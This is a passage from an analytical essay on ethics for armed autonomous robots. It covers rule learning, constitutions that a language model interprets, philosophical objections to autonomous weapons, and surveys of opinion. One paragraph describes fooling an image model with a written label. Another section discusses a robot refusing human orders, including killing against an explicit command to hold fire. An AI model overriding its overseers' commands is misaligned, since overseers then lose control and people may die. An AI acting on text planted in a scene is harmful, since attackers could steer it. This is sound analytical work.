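She might still have to decide how large the punishment should be. Suppose a robot earns 100 points on a patrol by shoving two people out of its way, and 60 points by walking round them. A punishment of 10 points per shove leaves 80 points for shoving, so the robot learns to shove. A punishment of 30 leaves only 40, so it learns to walk round. Neufeld avoids this dependence on the size of the punishment by treating compliance and the job as separate objectives. One way is to compare the number of violations first and use the points only to break ties. The robot then walks round people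 whatever the punishment. Neufeld reports that the method was effective with several techniques for balancing objectives, regardless of the size of the punishment.

A robot trained like this could react quickly, because it wouldn't need to prove anything during a fight. But the prover's guarantee covers only the verdicts it gave in training. The robot learns a tendency to comply, and it may behave differently in a scene it never practised. A game program also has the exact position of every ghost, whereas the guard robot has to infer from a few seconds of video that Ben attacked first. If engineers keep the supervisor running on the robot to catch violations, the supervisor becomes a filter and depends on the same learned inputs.

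*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) proposes that the learner acquire the rules as well. Its ethics module learns a set of reasons in the form of default rules. One might be "if someone is hurting another person, intervene". Priorities determine what the robot does when it can't meet two obligations at once. Engineers shouldn't then have to write out the rules themselves, and people should still be able to read and correct them. But the rules apply to morally relevant facts, so the robot still needs a way to establish whether Adam is hurting Ben or saving his life.

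### Principles that a language model interprets

An engineer can also write a few broad principles and have a language model apply them, as Google DeepMind does with its robot constitutions. The guard robot's principle might be "Protect people from unjustified violence, using as little force as possible." Before each action, the model uses a picture or description of the scene to judge whether the action complies.

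Such a model partly solves the problem of exceptions. Its training data included descriptions of choking, boxing and arrests, so it may handle all of them without a separate rule for each. It can also interpret the word "unjustified", which a conventional filter can't. People can read and debate the principle, and changing it takes a minute.

People who read a written principle can't tell from the text how a model will interpret it. Learning now shapes how the rule is interpreted rather than how the planner works, and this brings the problems of learned judgement, including sensitivity to wording and slow responses from the larger models. Two versions of a model could apply the same principle differently, so an update might change whom the robot restrains even if nobody has changed the text.

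Attackers can also fool a model with written text. In 2021, researchers at OpenAI stuck a handwritten label reading "iPod" on an apple, and their image model CLIP classified it as an iPod with 99.7% confidence. CLIP is an old model now, and developers train newer ones to resist such tricks. But a robot that interprets a scene with a language model still has to read signs and clothing, so it might mistake Adam for a police officer if he wore a jacket with "POLICE" on the back.

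An engineer can limit the damage by basing some of the filter's rules on what the robot is doing instead of on the people in front of it. The robot's own sensors can measure how hard it is gripping, where its hands are and how long it has held someone, without judging who started the fight. Constraints such as "never hold anyone by the neck" and "let go after thirty seconds unless a human guard confirms" would still work if the robot had mistaken a rescuer for an attacker. They would protect Adam better than they would protect the man running at the gate, since an armed robot can't undo a shot.

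## Whether a machine that follows the rules is judging morally

Many philosophers and officials think it would be wrong to let the armed robot at the depot gate decide whom to kill, even if engineers made it behave exactly as a conscientious soldier would. Such a robot would shout a warning when the soldier would, close the gate when that was enough, fire only when he would, and make no more mistakes than he does.

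On 13 November 2026, three days before the Geneva conference opened, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, argued that machines cannot understand the value of human life, assess context as people do or make the complex judgements that the law requires, according to the news site Common Dreams. He added that nobody can hold an object accountable when things go wrong. If the robot behaves like a good soldier, his objections about context and legal judgement no longer apply, because they concern what it does, but those about accountability and the value of life still do. Some philosophers add that a machine can't kill for the right reasons.

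### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, combine this objection with their claim that nobody can write moral judgement down as rules. The argument from reasons would apply even to a machine that always made the right choice:

1. Anyone who kills in war should do so for the moral reasons that justify the killing.
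2. A machine can't act for moral reasons, because it can't act for reasons at all.
3. Therefore, there is always something wrong with letting a machine choose whom to kill.

Purves and colleagues think there is a strong reason not to use such weapons, but that other considerations could outweigh it, for example if the machines made far fewer mistakes than soldiers.

Their case for the second premise depends on what acting for a reason requires. On one common view it requires a belief and a desire, and on another it requires an attitude of regarding something as counting in favour of the act. They think a computer has none of these. A soldier who lowers his rifle when the runner puts his hands up may believe that the man has given up and not want to kill someone helpless, whereas the robot lowers its gun because a variable has changed. Some philosophers would reply that a belief is any state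 that carries information and guides action, so the robot has beliefs of a sort, but it is harder to find anything in the robot that amounts to caring what happens to the runner.

Purves and colleagues support the first premise with two imaginary soldiers. One is a racist who enlists in a just war because he wants to kill people of the enemy's ethnic group, though he kills only lawful targets. The other is a sociopath who also obeys the law but is unmoved by moral considerations. Purves and colleagues expect us to be uneasy about both. The robot is more like the sociopath, since it doesn't act out of hatred. They accept that armies can't screen out every sociopath, but they think a policy of recruiting them would be much worse, and that deploying robots would resemble such a policy.

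The best reply is that soldiers owe other people right conduct, not right motives. Suppose the racist is guarding the gate when a man from the group he hates runs up with a grenade, and only a shot will stop him. The racist should shoot, even if he does it out of hatred. If his motive made the shot wrong, he ought to hold his fire and let people in the queue die. In *Moral Dimensions* (2008), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued that motives usually affect what an act reveals about a person rather than whether the act is permissible. The runner's family could reasonably despise the racist for his hatred, but they couldn't claim that he should have let the runner throw the grenade.

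Purves and colleagues can answer that the shot is still wrong in one respect, but that saving the people in the queue outweighs this. To test their answer, suppose we could choose between a racist sentry and a conscientious one who would fire exactly the same shots. Nearly everyone would still choose the conscientious one. But in real life we have good reason to distrust an armed racist, because he is more likely to mistake a telephone for a grenade, and it is hard to set that aside when we imagine this case.

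Suppose one surgeon feels nothing for her patients and 1% of them die, while another is devoted to his and 2% die. Most patients would presumably choose the first, so they wouldn't accept an extra percentage point of risk to have a surgeon who cared about them. If both surgeons had the same death rate, many people would still prefer the devoted one. So motives may matter a little, but not enough to rule out a robot that saved many lives.

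The argument also implies, oddly, that giving a landmine the ability to spare children would make it worse in one respect, and Purves and colleagues accept this. A mine that could distinguish soldiers from children would be choosing whom to kill, and doing so without the right reasons. An ordinary mine makes no choice, so the objection doesn't apply to it. They still regard the discriminating mine as an improvement because it would spare the children.

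Another reply is that the commander kills the runner, using the robot as his means. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, an article in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, disagrees with Sparrow and with Purves and colleagues, and concludes that autonomous weapons are not wrong in principle. Conroy similarly calls them "extensions of human will". On this view, the commander's reasons are the ones that matter, and he may have posted the robot to protect the labourers.

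His reasons are general, though. He didn't know the runner existed, and nobody considered whether this particular man had to die. MacIntosh thinks deploying a robot is ethically not much different from deploying a soldier, since either way the commander relies on an agent he doesn't directly control. But the soldier makes a judgement about the runner for reasons of his own, which Purves and colleagues think the robot can't do.

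### The responsibility gap

Even a conscientious soldier sometimes kills the wrong person, so a robot that is only as good as he is will do so too. A court can try the soldier. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argued that there would be nobody to try for the robot's crime. In his example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. It hasn't misidentified them. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much, or it may want revenge for the destruction of other robots. His argument is:

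1. An army may use a type of weapon only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. Nobody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths that a truly autonomous weapon causes.
3. Therefore, an army may not use such weapons.

Sparrow thinks that accepting responsibility for killing our enemies is the least we owe them, and that if nobody does, we treat them like vermin. The relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why the killing took place, and courts can't deter war crimes if there is nobody to prosecute. He accepts that any war will include some accidents that are nobody's fault, but he objects to a weapon that typically leaves nobody to blame.

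He considers three candidates for blame and rejects them all:

| Candidate | Why Sparrow thinks blame would be unfair | Best reply |
|---|---|---|
| The programmer | A machine that learns may do things she could neither predict nor control, like a grown-up child | She chose to release a machine without establishing its limits |
| The commander | If the weapon really chooses its targets, his orders don't determine what it does | He knew this when he sent it |
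| The machine | Punishment requires suffering, and the machine can't suffer | People can disarm or reprogram it, which prevents further crimes |

The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* goes further than the last of these replies and argues that a useful military robot would need to interpret and respond to human blame. Arkin's guilt variable is a crude version of this. It rises when operators criticise the robot, and it can switch off the robot's weapons. Sparrow would call that a repair rather than a punishment. He thinks a machine could deserve punishment only if its suffering moved us as a person's does. But then its destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death, so sending it to war in a soldier's place would no longer spare anyone.

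The argument about the commander is more important in practice, because armies already hold commanders responsible when a shot they ordered misses its target. Sparrow finds it odd to apply this rule to a weapon that its makers advertise as smart. He prefers to compare autonomous weapons with child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control but are too young to bear full responsibility.

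Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use this comparison against him. Joseph Kony, who led the Lord's Resistance Army in central Africa, abducted children, armed them and sent them to kill. Nobody doubts that he and his lieutenants are responsible for those killings. Simpson and Müller contrast this with the murder of the toddler James Bulger by two ten-year-olds in England in 1993. They argue that if the boys' parents could not have foreseen the murder, nobody was fully responsible for it. Kony is responsible because he gave deadly weapons to children who weren't competent to use them. A commander who sends out a robot that isn't competent to use its weapons is responsible in the same way.

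This seems a convincing answer for badly made robots. It is less clear whom to blame if the robot was thoroughly tested and still killed a labourer. Simpson and Müller approach this question by asking who is to blame when a bridge collapses:

- If someone drove a seven-ton truck over a bridge with a five-ton limit, the driver is to blame.
- If the concrete contained too much sand, the engineer is to blame, and probably the inspector too.
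- If the bridge met a reasonable standard but fell in a flood expected once in 300 years, nobody may be to blame.

Simpson and Müller propose dividing responsibility for robots in advance. Public authorities would set the required reliability, engineers would have to meet it, and commanders would have to use the robot only in the conditions it was built for. Anyone who failed in these duties would be to blame for the resulting deaths. Simpson and Müller accept that if everyone did their duty and the robot still killed a civilian, nobody would be to blame. They argue that a robot could be permissible even if it attacked, say, one civilian for every hundred combatants, provided nobody could reasonably have made it more reliable.

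Even then, someone could owe compensation. A drug company may have to compensate a patient who suffers a known side effect, even though it was right to sell the drug. The labourer's widow could likewise receive money and an explanation, but she would have nobody to blame. That would not satisfy Sparrow, although the same thing already happens when a soldier makes a reasonable mistake.

### Whether the risk is fair

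Simpson and Müller think that the fairness of the risk matters more than finding someone to blame for every death. Robots reduce the risk to the soldiers they replace, but enemy civilians remain exposed, and they never agreed to it. To show when such a policy is fair, the paper compares ways of reducing a danger to 20 million people:

| Policy | Each person's risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
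| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Halve everyone's risk | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Protect most people at the expense of a few | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| Protect half completely and halve the risk for the rest | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Protecting most people by endangering a few is unfair because a million people end up with five times their original risk, even though this saves more lives than halving everyone's risk. The last policy is also unequal, but it makes everyone safer. Simpson and Müller argue that robots are acceptable if they resemble that policy. The robots must expose enemy civilians to less risk of wrongful death than an all-human army would, and that risk must be as low as technology allows.

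Simpson and Müller's comparison assumes that the war happens either way. Daily Times' *UN, Red Cross call for restrictions on 'killer robots'* reported a joint appeal in 2023 by the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the Red Cross, Mirjana Spoljaric, who warned that these weapons may make conflict more likely by seeming to reduce its risks. If robots halved the risk to civilians in each war but made wars three times as common, the overall risk to civilians would rise by half. A robot could therefore meet both of Simpson and Müller's conditions in every war and still leave civilians worse off.

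### Accepting responsibility in advance

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could close the gap by signing a "blank check", accepting responsibility beforehand for whatever the robots do. Someone who guarantees a friend's loan similarly has to pay if the friend defaults, though he has done nothing wrong. But signing doesn't make anyone more to blame for a malfunction he couldn't have foreseen, and the same is true of the signatures that Arkin's responsibility advisor collects.

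In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke instead proposes using the military chain of command, in which several people already share responsibility for what a unit does. John Danaher's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, an article for the technology-ethics institute IEET, describes legal scholar Neha Jain's work on existing doctrines that could help. One makes commanders liable for crimes they should have prevented their subordinates from committing, but it would need some adaptation because a robot can't commit a crime.

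These proposals show that the gap is partly a matter of law and organisation. Türk considers a complete ban appropriate wherever states can't rule out foreseeable risks of serious violations or diluted responsibility, according to Blick's *Volker Türk*, a Swiss newspaper report. Read strictly, that standard would also ban many weapons other than robots.

People who accept responsibility for a robot may also suffer psychologically. *Conscientious Centaurs* (Alexander, 2025) suggests that people who work closely with autonomous weapons may become "enmeshed" with them and suffer moral injury, which is lasting distress at having taken part in something that violates one's moral beliefs. The paper raises this possibility in response to the claim that such weapons will spare soldiers the mental burden of killing.

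Sparrow's argument is also hard to reconcile with the argument from reasons. He imagines weapons that act on something like their own desires, beliefs and values, so he thinks their commanders don't control them. Purves and colleagues deny that a machine could have any of these. If they are right, the robot looks much more like a complicated artillery shell, and holding its commander responsible is easier. A critic of autonomous weapons can't rely on both arguments without explaining how a robot can make its own choices without having reasons for them.

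### Dignity and respect

When Türk said that machines can't understand the value of a life, he was drawing on an argument about the dignity of the person who dies:

1. Nobody may kill a person unless someone who can grasp what it means to take a life has made the decision.
2. A machine can't grasp this.
3. Therefore, nobody may leave the decision to a machine, however accurate it is.

Peter Asaro, a philosopher, defended a version of this in a 2012 article, *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems*. He compared the decision to kill with a trial, in which the accused is entitled to have a human consider the case and whether the rules should apply to it. Without this, he argued, a killing is arbitrary. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, told the Human Rights Council in 2013 that a human should make the decision to kill and take moral responsibility for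 each death. He later argued that a machine reduces its victims to objects, and that they cannot appeal to its humanity.

The Red Cross has likewise maintained that it matters not only whether people die but also how, including how the decision is made. In their 2023 appeal, Guterres and Spoljaric called the autonomous targeting of human beings a moral line that nobody should cross. *When Machines Decide Who Dies* (Jaura, 2026) reports a similar warning from Soka Gakkai International, a Buddhist organisation, that such targeting can erase the individual behind the data and trivialise killing.

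One reply to the dignity argument is that artillery shells and mines don't grasp the value of life either. Its defenders can answer that a gunner does, but a gunner who fires at a map reference ten miles away usually has no idea who is there. He decides that anyone at that place may die, while the commander at the depot decides that the robot may shoot anyone who attacks the queue with a weapon and can't be stopped in a milder way. It is hard to see why killing a man for being in a certain place would be more respectful than killing him for attacking people with a grenade. Unlike the shell, the robot also gives him a chance to surrender.

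Mines are a less useful comparison for defenders of robots, because many people think mines are wrong too. Sparrow objects to anti-personnel mines partly because nobody takes responsibility for deciding who dies, and most states have banned them by treaty. But states banned them mainly because they kill civilians indiscriminately, often long after a war has ended. A robot that could tell civilians from combatants as well as a good soldier can wouldn't have that fault.

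Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, tries to explain what respect is missing when a robot kills. He draws on Thomas Nagel's idea that even in war, people must treat their enemies as persons, so that an attack remains a relation between one human being and another. Sparrow concedes that the case for autonomous targeting in some restricted settings is stronger than critics usually admit, and that his own argument is strongest if the robot itself does the killing. If soldiers kill by means of the robot, whether they show disrespect depends largely on convention, much as it does with the treatment of corpses. He still thinks this is enough to justify a ban.

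One objection to killing by robot rests on convention, and it is easy to underrate. Armies forbid mutilating dead enemies because of what it expresses, even though it does the dead no further harm. If most people regard death by robot as degrading, an army that kills with robots knowingly inflicts a degrading death. But conventions change. Many people once thought submarine attacks dishonourable, and few object to them on that ground today.

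Another version of the argument treats soldiering as a kind of contract. Soldiers give up their right not to be attacked, but only for attacks by people who understand what it means to kill. That would explain why a robot's attack wrongs even a lawful target. But soldiers already accept that shells and guided missiles may kill them, so the contract would need a specific clause about robots, and it is unclear why we should think it has one.

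The comparison with artillery helps much less in policing, because nobody thinks that police officers may use artillery. People expect an officer to listen to a suspect's explanation and to change her mind if it is a good one. Asaro's comparison with a trial is therefore more persuasive at a police checkpoint than on a battlefield. Türk opposes both lethal and less-lethal autonomous weapons in policing. According to Blick, his reason is that machines can't continually assess whether force is necessary and whether milder means are available, so their use of force would always be unlawful. Tests could one day show that machines can make these assessments, but a suspect would still have a claim to be heard by a person.

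### Whether safe robots would be enough

All these objections concern robots that kill. van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, doubt that anyone should build robots that reason about morality for any purpose. They go through the reasons that machine ethicists usually give and argue that none of them is good enough. Their objections are set out here beside the best answer that applies to an armed robot:

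| Reason for building moral machines | Objection | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Robots will inevitably enter situations where morality matters | They needn't make the moral decisions there. Corti, an AI that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, only advises the operator | With eight seconds to act, there may be no time to advise anyone |
| Moral reasoning will stop robots harming people | Engineers prevent harm with guards, sensors and limits on use | A gun that could never harm anyone couldn't stop an attacker |
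| Complex robots will do things that nobody predicted | Keep them in restricted settings, such as a board game | An enemy will try to change the setting |
| People will trust moral robots more | People should trust designers and certification, and it is inconsistent to call robots unpredictable and ask for trust | A certifier still needs a standard for the use of force |
| Moral robots will refuse misuse | The right refusal is often unclear. A car that detects alcohol might strand a woman fleeing a violent partner | Some orders, such as shooting prisoners, are clearly wrong |
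| Robots could reason about morality better than people | There is no agreed moral truth to measure them by, and people might lose the skill | The laws of war supply a standard that states have agreed on |
| Building them will teach us about morality | Emotion and circumstance shape human morality, so programming a theory explains little about it | Programming a rule can still expose contradictions in it |

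van Wynsberghe and Robbins want engineers to aim for "safe robots" and to stop calling them moral, because the word encourages people to believe that a machine cares about them. They also call for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills. The point about language is a good one, especially for a robot that looks after a lonely person. But changing the name wouldn't change what the software at the gate has to do.

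Safety engineering works well for a lawnmower because its blades should never touch anybody. An armed guard robot has to hurt some people and not others, so its engineers can't define "safe" without deciding when force is justified. They would have to put rules about surrender, necessity and bystanders into the safety specification. Machine ethicists call a robot that follows such rules an explicit ethical agent, and it doesn't need to care about anyone to be one.

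van Wynsberghe and Robbins have a better answer available, which is not to give the robot a gun. The robot could close the gate, sound an alarm and show the runner's hand to a human guard, much as Corti advises an emergency operator. This would avoid the objections about reasons and dignity too. The cost is that some attackers would reach the queue before the guard could respond. How much that matters depends on how often it would happen, and on how often an armed robot would shoot someone like the man with the telephone.

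Machine ethicists argue that robots can't always be kept out of moral decisions. The roboticist Matthias Scheutz has pointed out that almost any ordinary situation can turn into one where both acting and doing nothing may harm somebody. van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that, by this reasoning, even kettles and telephones would be moral agents. Their reply seems hasty, since a kettle has hardly any actions to choose between. In a 2021 response to their paper, Paul Formosa and Malcolm Ryan argued that people should stop debating moral machines in general and ask which kinds are appropriate for which purposes. Someone taking that approach could accept a care robot that weighs a patient's wishes against his safety and still reject a robot that decides whom to shoot.

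AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* argues more broadly against relying on safety alone, because machines that are both generally intelligent and good would have to make their own moral judgements, meaning judgements about what is right that don't reduce to something else. A robot with one narrow task may not need this ability, but doing without it becomes harder as the robot's range of tasks grows.

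### What better technology could change

Engineers could in principle answer the objections about performance. Tests could establish whether a robot recognises surrender, and whether it chooses a warning over a shot as reliably as a trained officer. More accurate robots could also satisfy Simpson and Müller's conditions on risk. They would cause fewer wrongful deaths, but lawmakers would still have to decide who is responsible for the rest.

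Greater accuracy can't resolve the objections about reasons and dignity, because both apply even to a robot that shoots only the right people. It can only outweigh those objections, as Purves and colleagues allow. A machine that really understood and cared about the people in front of it might resolve them, but its own destruction would probably matter morally, so an army could no longer treat it as expendable. Sparrow's argument from convention differs from both objections because it could become stronger or weaker as public attitudes changed, even if the robots stayed the same.

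Some problems would grow as the robots improved. Commanders would have more reason to remove human supervisors, who are slow and depend on radio links that an enemy can jam. Governments might go to war more readily. Soldiers would get less practice deciding when to shoot, although armies would still need people with that experience to write the robots' rules and investigate their mistakes.

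## What people say such a robot should be able to do

Sparrow's argument from convention depends on what most people find degrading, which surveys can help to establish. Pollsters usually ask only whether people support autonomous weapons or want to ban them. Moshkina and Arkin, in *Lethality and Autonomous Systems*, asked which rules the machine should follow, whether it may refuse an order, and whether emotions would improve it. Lilia Moshkina worked in Arkin's laboratory, and their survey began the army-funded project that later produced the ethical governor. The survey closed in October 2007 with 430 usable responses from roboticists, soldiers, policymakers and the general public.

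### Less human control, less acceptance

Moshkina and Arkin asked the same questions about a human soldier, a robot that a soldier controls, and an autonomous robot that makes its own decisions, including whether to kill. They told respondents to assume that the autonomous robot would operate under the same rules of engagement as a soldier. These are the shares who found each acceptable in six jobs:

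| Job | Human soldier | Soldier-controlled robot | Autonomous robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 91% | 93% | 85% |
| Sentry | 88% | 87% | 73% |
| Hostage rescue | 92% | 74% | 41% |
| Direct combat | 81% | 68% | 40% |
| Prison guard | 79% | 63% | 40% |
| Crowd control | 78% | 54% | 30% |

The gap in acceptance between soldiers and autonomous robots is widest for hostage rescue and crowd control, where civilians would be close by. Only 21% of the general public accepted an autonomous robot for crowd control.

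The robot at the depot gate is a sentry, but it also faces a queue of sixty people, so it combines one of the most accepted jobs with the least accepted. The 73% for sentries may not apply to armed ones. The wording of that item, which Moshkina and Arkin give in a separate paper on the roboticists, also covered "perimeter surveillance" and didn't mention shooting, so many respondents may have pictured a robot that watches a fence and raises the alarm.

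Acceptance was lower when the question included taking human life. On average across open war and covert operations, at home and abroad, 68% of respondents accepted a soldier taking life, 56% a soldier-controlled robot and 33% an autonomous one. Acceptance of the autonomous robot was highest, at 41%, for open war on home territory. Respondents were told that the killing would be consistent with the laws of war, so those who rejected the robot either objected to lawful killing by a machine or didn't believe that a machine could keep to the law.

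### Stricter standards than a soldier's

Asked what ethical standards a robot should meet, 66% of respondents said higher standards than a soldier's, 32% said the same and 2% said lower. Respondents with military experience were the least demanding, though 58% of them chose higher standards.

A robot that behaved exactly as well as the average soldier would thus have satisfied about a third of the sample. It is less clear what would have satisfied the rest, because the question didn't distinguish between two meanings of "higher". The word could mean breaking the same rules less often, which is what Arkin hoped robots would do, or obeying stricter rules, such as never firing before a warning has failed. An engineer would have to build a different robot depending on which meaning people intended.

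Respondents were more likely to say that the laws of war apply to robots (84%) than that "additional moral standards" do (60%). For soldiers, the figures were 95% and 77%. Moshkina and Arkin suggest that people apply a standard more readily when it is concrete. Some of the 16% who didn't apply the laws of war to robots may have thought, like the governments in Geneva, that those laws bind people rather than robots.

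### Refusing an order

Moshkina and Arkin asked whether a robot may refuse an unethical order from a human. Of all respondents, 59% agreed, 9% disagreed and 16% strongly disagreed. The rest were neutral or had no opinion. Support was highest among the general public (66%) and lowest among policymakers (49%).

Moshkina and Arkin concluded that respondents thought it more important for a robot to behave ethically than to stay under human control. That is hard to reconcile with how reluctant the same people were to accept the robot under the least human control. Since 59% accepted a robot refusing an order and no more than 41% accepted autonomous killing in any situation, at least 18% must have accepted the first while rejecting the second.

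The two views are compatible if refusing means holding fire. If the gate robot can shoot only when it and a human guard agree, it can refuse to shoot a man who has surrendered, and the guard can stop it from shooting a labourer. The robot has a veto but can't decide alone to kill anyone. Arkin's governor has a similar veto, except that two people acting together can override it.

If the guard recognises a grenade and orders the robot to shoot, but the robot has classified the object as a telephone and refuses, people in the queue may die. Respondents who approved of refusal were probably imagining a robot that is right about which orders are unethical.

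The conflict with human control is sharper when the order is to hold fire. Suppose the guard tells the robot not to shoot, and the robot calculates that ten people will die if it obeys. If the robot is allowed to refuse this order as unethical, it will kill a man against a human's explicit command. Few of the people who want a human in charge would accept that. A general question about unethical orders covers both this case and that of the surrendering man, so pollsters would need to ask about them separately to find out what kind of refusal people want.

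### Sympathy, guilt and anger

Respondents also judged whether particular emotions might benefit a military robot:

| Emotion | Agreed that it might help |
|---|---|
| Sympathy | 59% |
| Guilt | 49% |
| Fear | 36% |
| Happiness | 28% |
| Anger | 11% |

Three-quarters of respondents rejected anger, which fits Arkin's argument that robots would behave better without it. But a majority wanted sympathy, which suggests that many people don't want a robot with no emotions at all. Arkin later gave his design a variable called guilt, but no equivalent for sympathy. It is also unclear from the question whether people wanted the robot to feel sympathy, which no engineer knows how to make a robot do, or only to act as a sympathetic soldier would.

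### Whom people would blame

Sparrow argued that nobody could fairly be held responsible for the deaths an autonomous weapon causes. Moshkina and Arkin's respondents had little difficulty finding someone. For a lethal mistake by each kind of fighter, these shares held each party significantly or very significantly responsible:

| Party | Soldier's mistake | Soldier-controlled robot's mistake | Autonomous robot's mistake |
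|---|---|---|---|
| The soldier | 86% | 89% | Not asked |
| Higher military authorities | 71% | 68% | 77% |
| The robot's designer | Not asked | 40% | 71% |
| Politicians | 44% | 48% | 58% |
| The robot itself | Not asked | 18% | 41% |

When the soldier was no longer in control, respondents shifted much of the blame to the designer, whose figure rose by 31 points. Respondents with military experience blamed designers about as much as they blamed commanders. 41% of people held the autonomous robot itself significantly responsible, and another 41% said it was not responsible at all.

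These answers show that people would look for someone to blame, which matters to a government that has to explain a wrongful death. They don't refute Sparrow, because the question left open whether the designer had tested the robot properly and whether the commander could have foreseen the mistake. Someone who blamed the designer might well excuse one who had tested the robot properly.

Respondents also doubted Arkin's main reason for building such robots, which was to save civilian lives. Although 53% saw this as a significant benefit, 67% saw a significant risk to civilians. Saving soldiers' lives was the most widely recognised benefit, at 79%, but 69% thought robots would make wars easier to start.

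### Who answered in 2007

None of these percentages is a reliable estimate of what the public thought, even in 2007. Moshkina and Arkin recruited through robotics conferences, online groups and articles in magazines such as *The Economist*, and most people had to request a link to take part. More than half of the 430 respondents had experience of robotics research, 89% were men, and 86% had a positive attitude towards robots. The "general public" group consisted of the 116 people who had no experience of robotics research, policymaking or the military. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about nine points.

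Another 87 people started the survey but did not finish it. Many of them stopped at the questions about jobs and killing, and Moshkina and Arkin thought the subject had probably made them uncomfortable. If so, the published figures overstate acceptance. Moshkina and Arkin ran statistical tests only on the roboticists, whom they considered the best-covered group, and described the other comparisons as mostly qualitative.

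The comparisons within the sample are more useful than the totals. The same people judged soldiers and both kinds of robot, so the sharp fall in acceptance for the autonomous robot can't result from differences between groups of respondents. Among the roboticists, the order of the questions about jobs and killing made no difference. But the survey is nearly twenty years old, and people who have since seen armed drones in the news and talked to chatbots may answer differently.

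### Carpenter's poll and the reasons behind it

The political scientist Charli Carpenter put the question to a broader sample in 2013. She surveyed 1,000 Americans through the polling company YouGov, matched to the population on characteristics such as age, sex, race and education. According to openDemocracy's *How scared are people of “killer robots” and why does it matter?*, 55% opposed autonomous weapons, 26% supported them and 18% were unsure. Nearly 40% of all respondents were strongly opposed, and 53% supported a campaign to ban the weapons.

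Carpenter tested whether frightening language had produced the opposition. Half the sample read about "lethal robots" and the other half read about weapons described in drier military terms. She varied the name of the ban campaign in the same way. The answers hardly changed, which is good evidence that the label "killer robots" wasn't responsible, though years of films about murderous machines could have influenced both halves equally.

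She also asked people to explain their answers. In her first analysis of about half the comments, opponents most often said that machines can't match human judgement of a situation. Many others mentioned accountability, empathy or the risk of error. Supporters mostly wanted to protect American troops. Good Authority reports almost no sign that anyone thought such weapons might reduce war crimes, so Arkin's central argument had made little impression on the public.

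Carpenter found the strongest opposition among active-duty troops, whereas Moshkina and Arkin's military respondents accepted robots more readily than their respondents from the general public did. Neither result deserves much weight. Only about one American adult in 200 is on active duty, so a matched sample of 1,000 would include roughly five. Moshkina and Arkin had 127 respondents with military experience, but they had volunteered for a survey about robots.

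### International polls

The Open Roboethics initiative, which began at the University of British Columbia, has run surveys on many kinds of robot. In one, it asked whether a care robot in a home should fetch a drink for an alcoholic whose doctor had told her to stop drinking. People's answers depended on who owned the robot, which suggests that their views on whether a robot may refuse depend partly on whose instructions it is supposed to follow. Researchers could test this in a military survey by varying who gives the order.

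In 2015 the group published a survey of about 1,000 volunteers from more than fifty countries on autonomous weapons. Two-thirds wanted to ban all such weapons, and 85% opposed using them to attack. If their country were at war, 71% would rather it used remote-controlled weapons, and 60% would rather be attacked by remote-controlled weapons than by autonomous ones. The last answer is relevant to the argument from dignity because respondents were imagining themselves as the target. But they may have preferred a human operator because they expected fewer mistakes.

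The polling company Ipsos asked adults in many countries about weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention:

| Year of survey | Countries | Opposed their use in war | Supported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 23 | 56% | 24% |
| 2018 | 26 | 61% | 22% |
| 2020 | 28 | About 61% | 21% |

The list of countries changed, so the small rise may not reflect any change of opinion. In 2018, two-thirds of opponents said such weapons would cross a moral line, and just over half said they would be unaccountable. People could choose more than one reason.

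A newer survey found much less hostility. For *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, in January 2026. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). Three of the uses, such as recommending evacuation routes, involved no lethal force. The other three were identifying targets for air strikes, suggesting attacks during combat, and running a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

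The last of these was the least popular in every country, but its average rating fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in the United Kingdom (3.89). (The paper also gives the midpoint as 3.5, which doesn't fit a scale from 1 to 7.) An average near the middle can hide a lot of strong opposition, so it isn't directly comparable with the share of people who say no. The wording probably matters too. Jungherr and colleagues described a *defence* system that destroys *enemy* units, so respondents could assume that the machine had identified its targets correctly. The earlier Ipsos question didn't imply this.

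Jungherr and colleagues also measured how strongly people objected in principle to machines making life-and-death decisions. Stronger objections predicted lower ratings for the autonomous weapon, but the belief that AI benefits society predicted higher ratings about four times as strongly. Unexpectedly, people who saw greater risks in AI rated the weapon slightly higher. One explanation Jungherr and colleagues offer is that people who consider AI powerful don't want their own army to lack it while other countries have it.

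### The American polls of 2025 and 2026

American polls offer some support for that explanation. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reported a poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project in which 48% of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39% supported it. Support, which Gallup called "conditional", rose to 53% if other countries were developing them. So at least 14% of respondents would accept such weapons in an arms race but not otherwise, and their objection can't be an absolute moral one.

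Several more polls followed a dispute in early 2026. YouGov (2026) explains that the Pentagon wanted to use AI tools from the developer Anthropic for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The results on weapons depended a good deal on what the pollster asked:

- ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) surveyed 1,976 adults on 25 February. Only 21% favoured deploying AI-controlled weapons, while 49% favoured research on them without deployment. ITIF is a think tank that studies technology policy.
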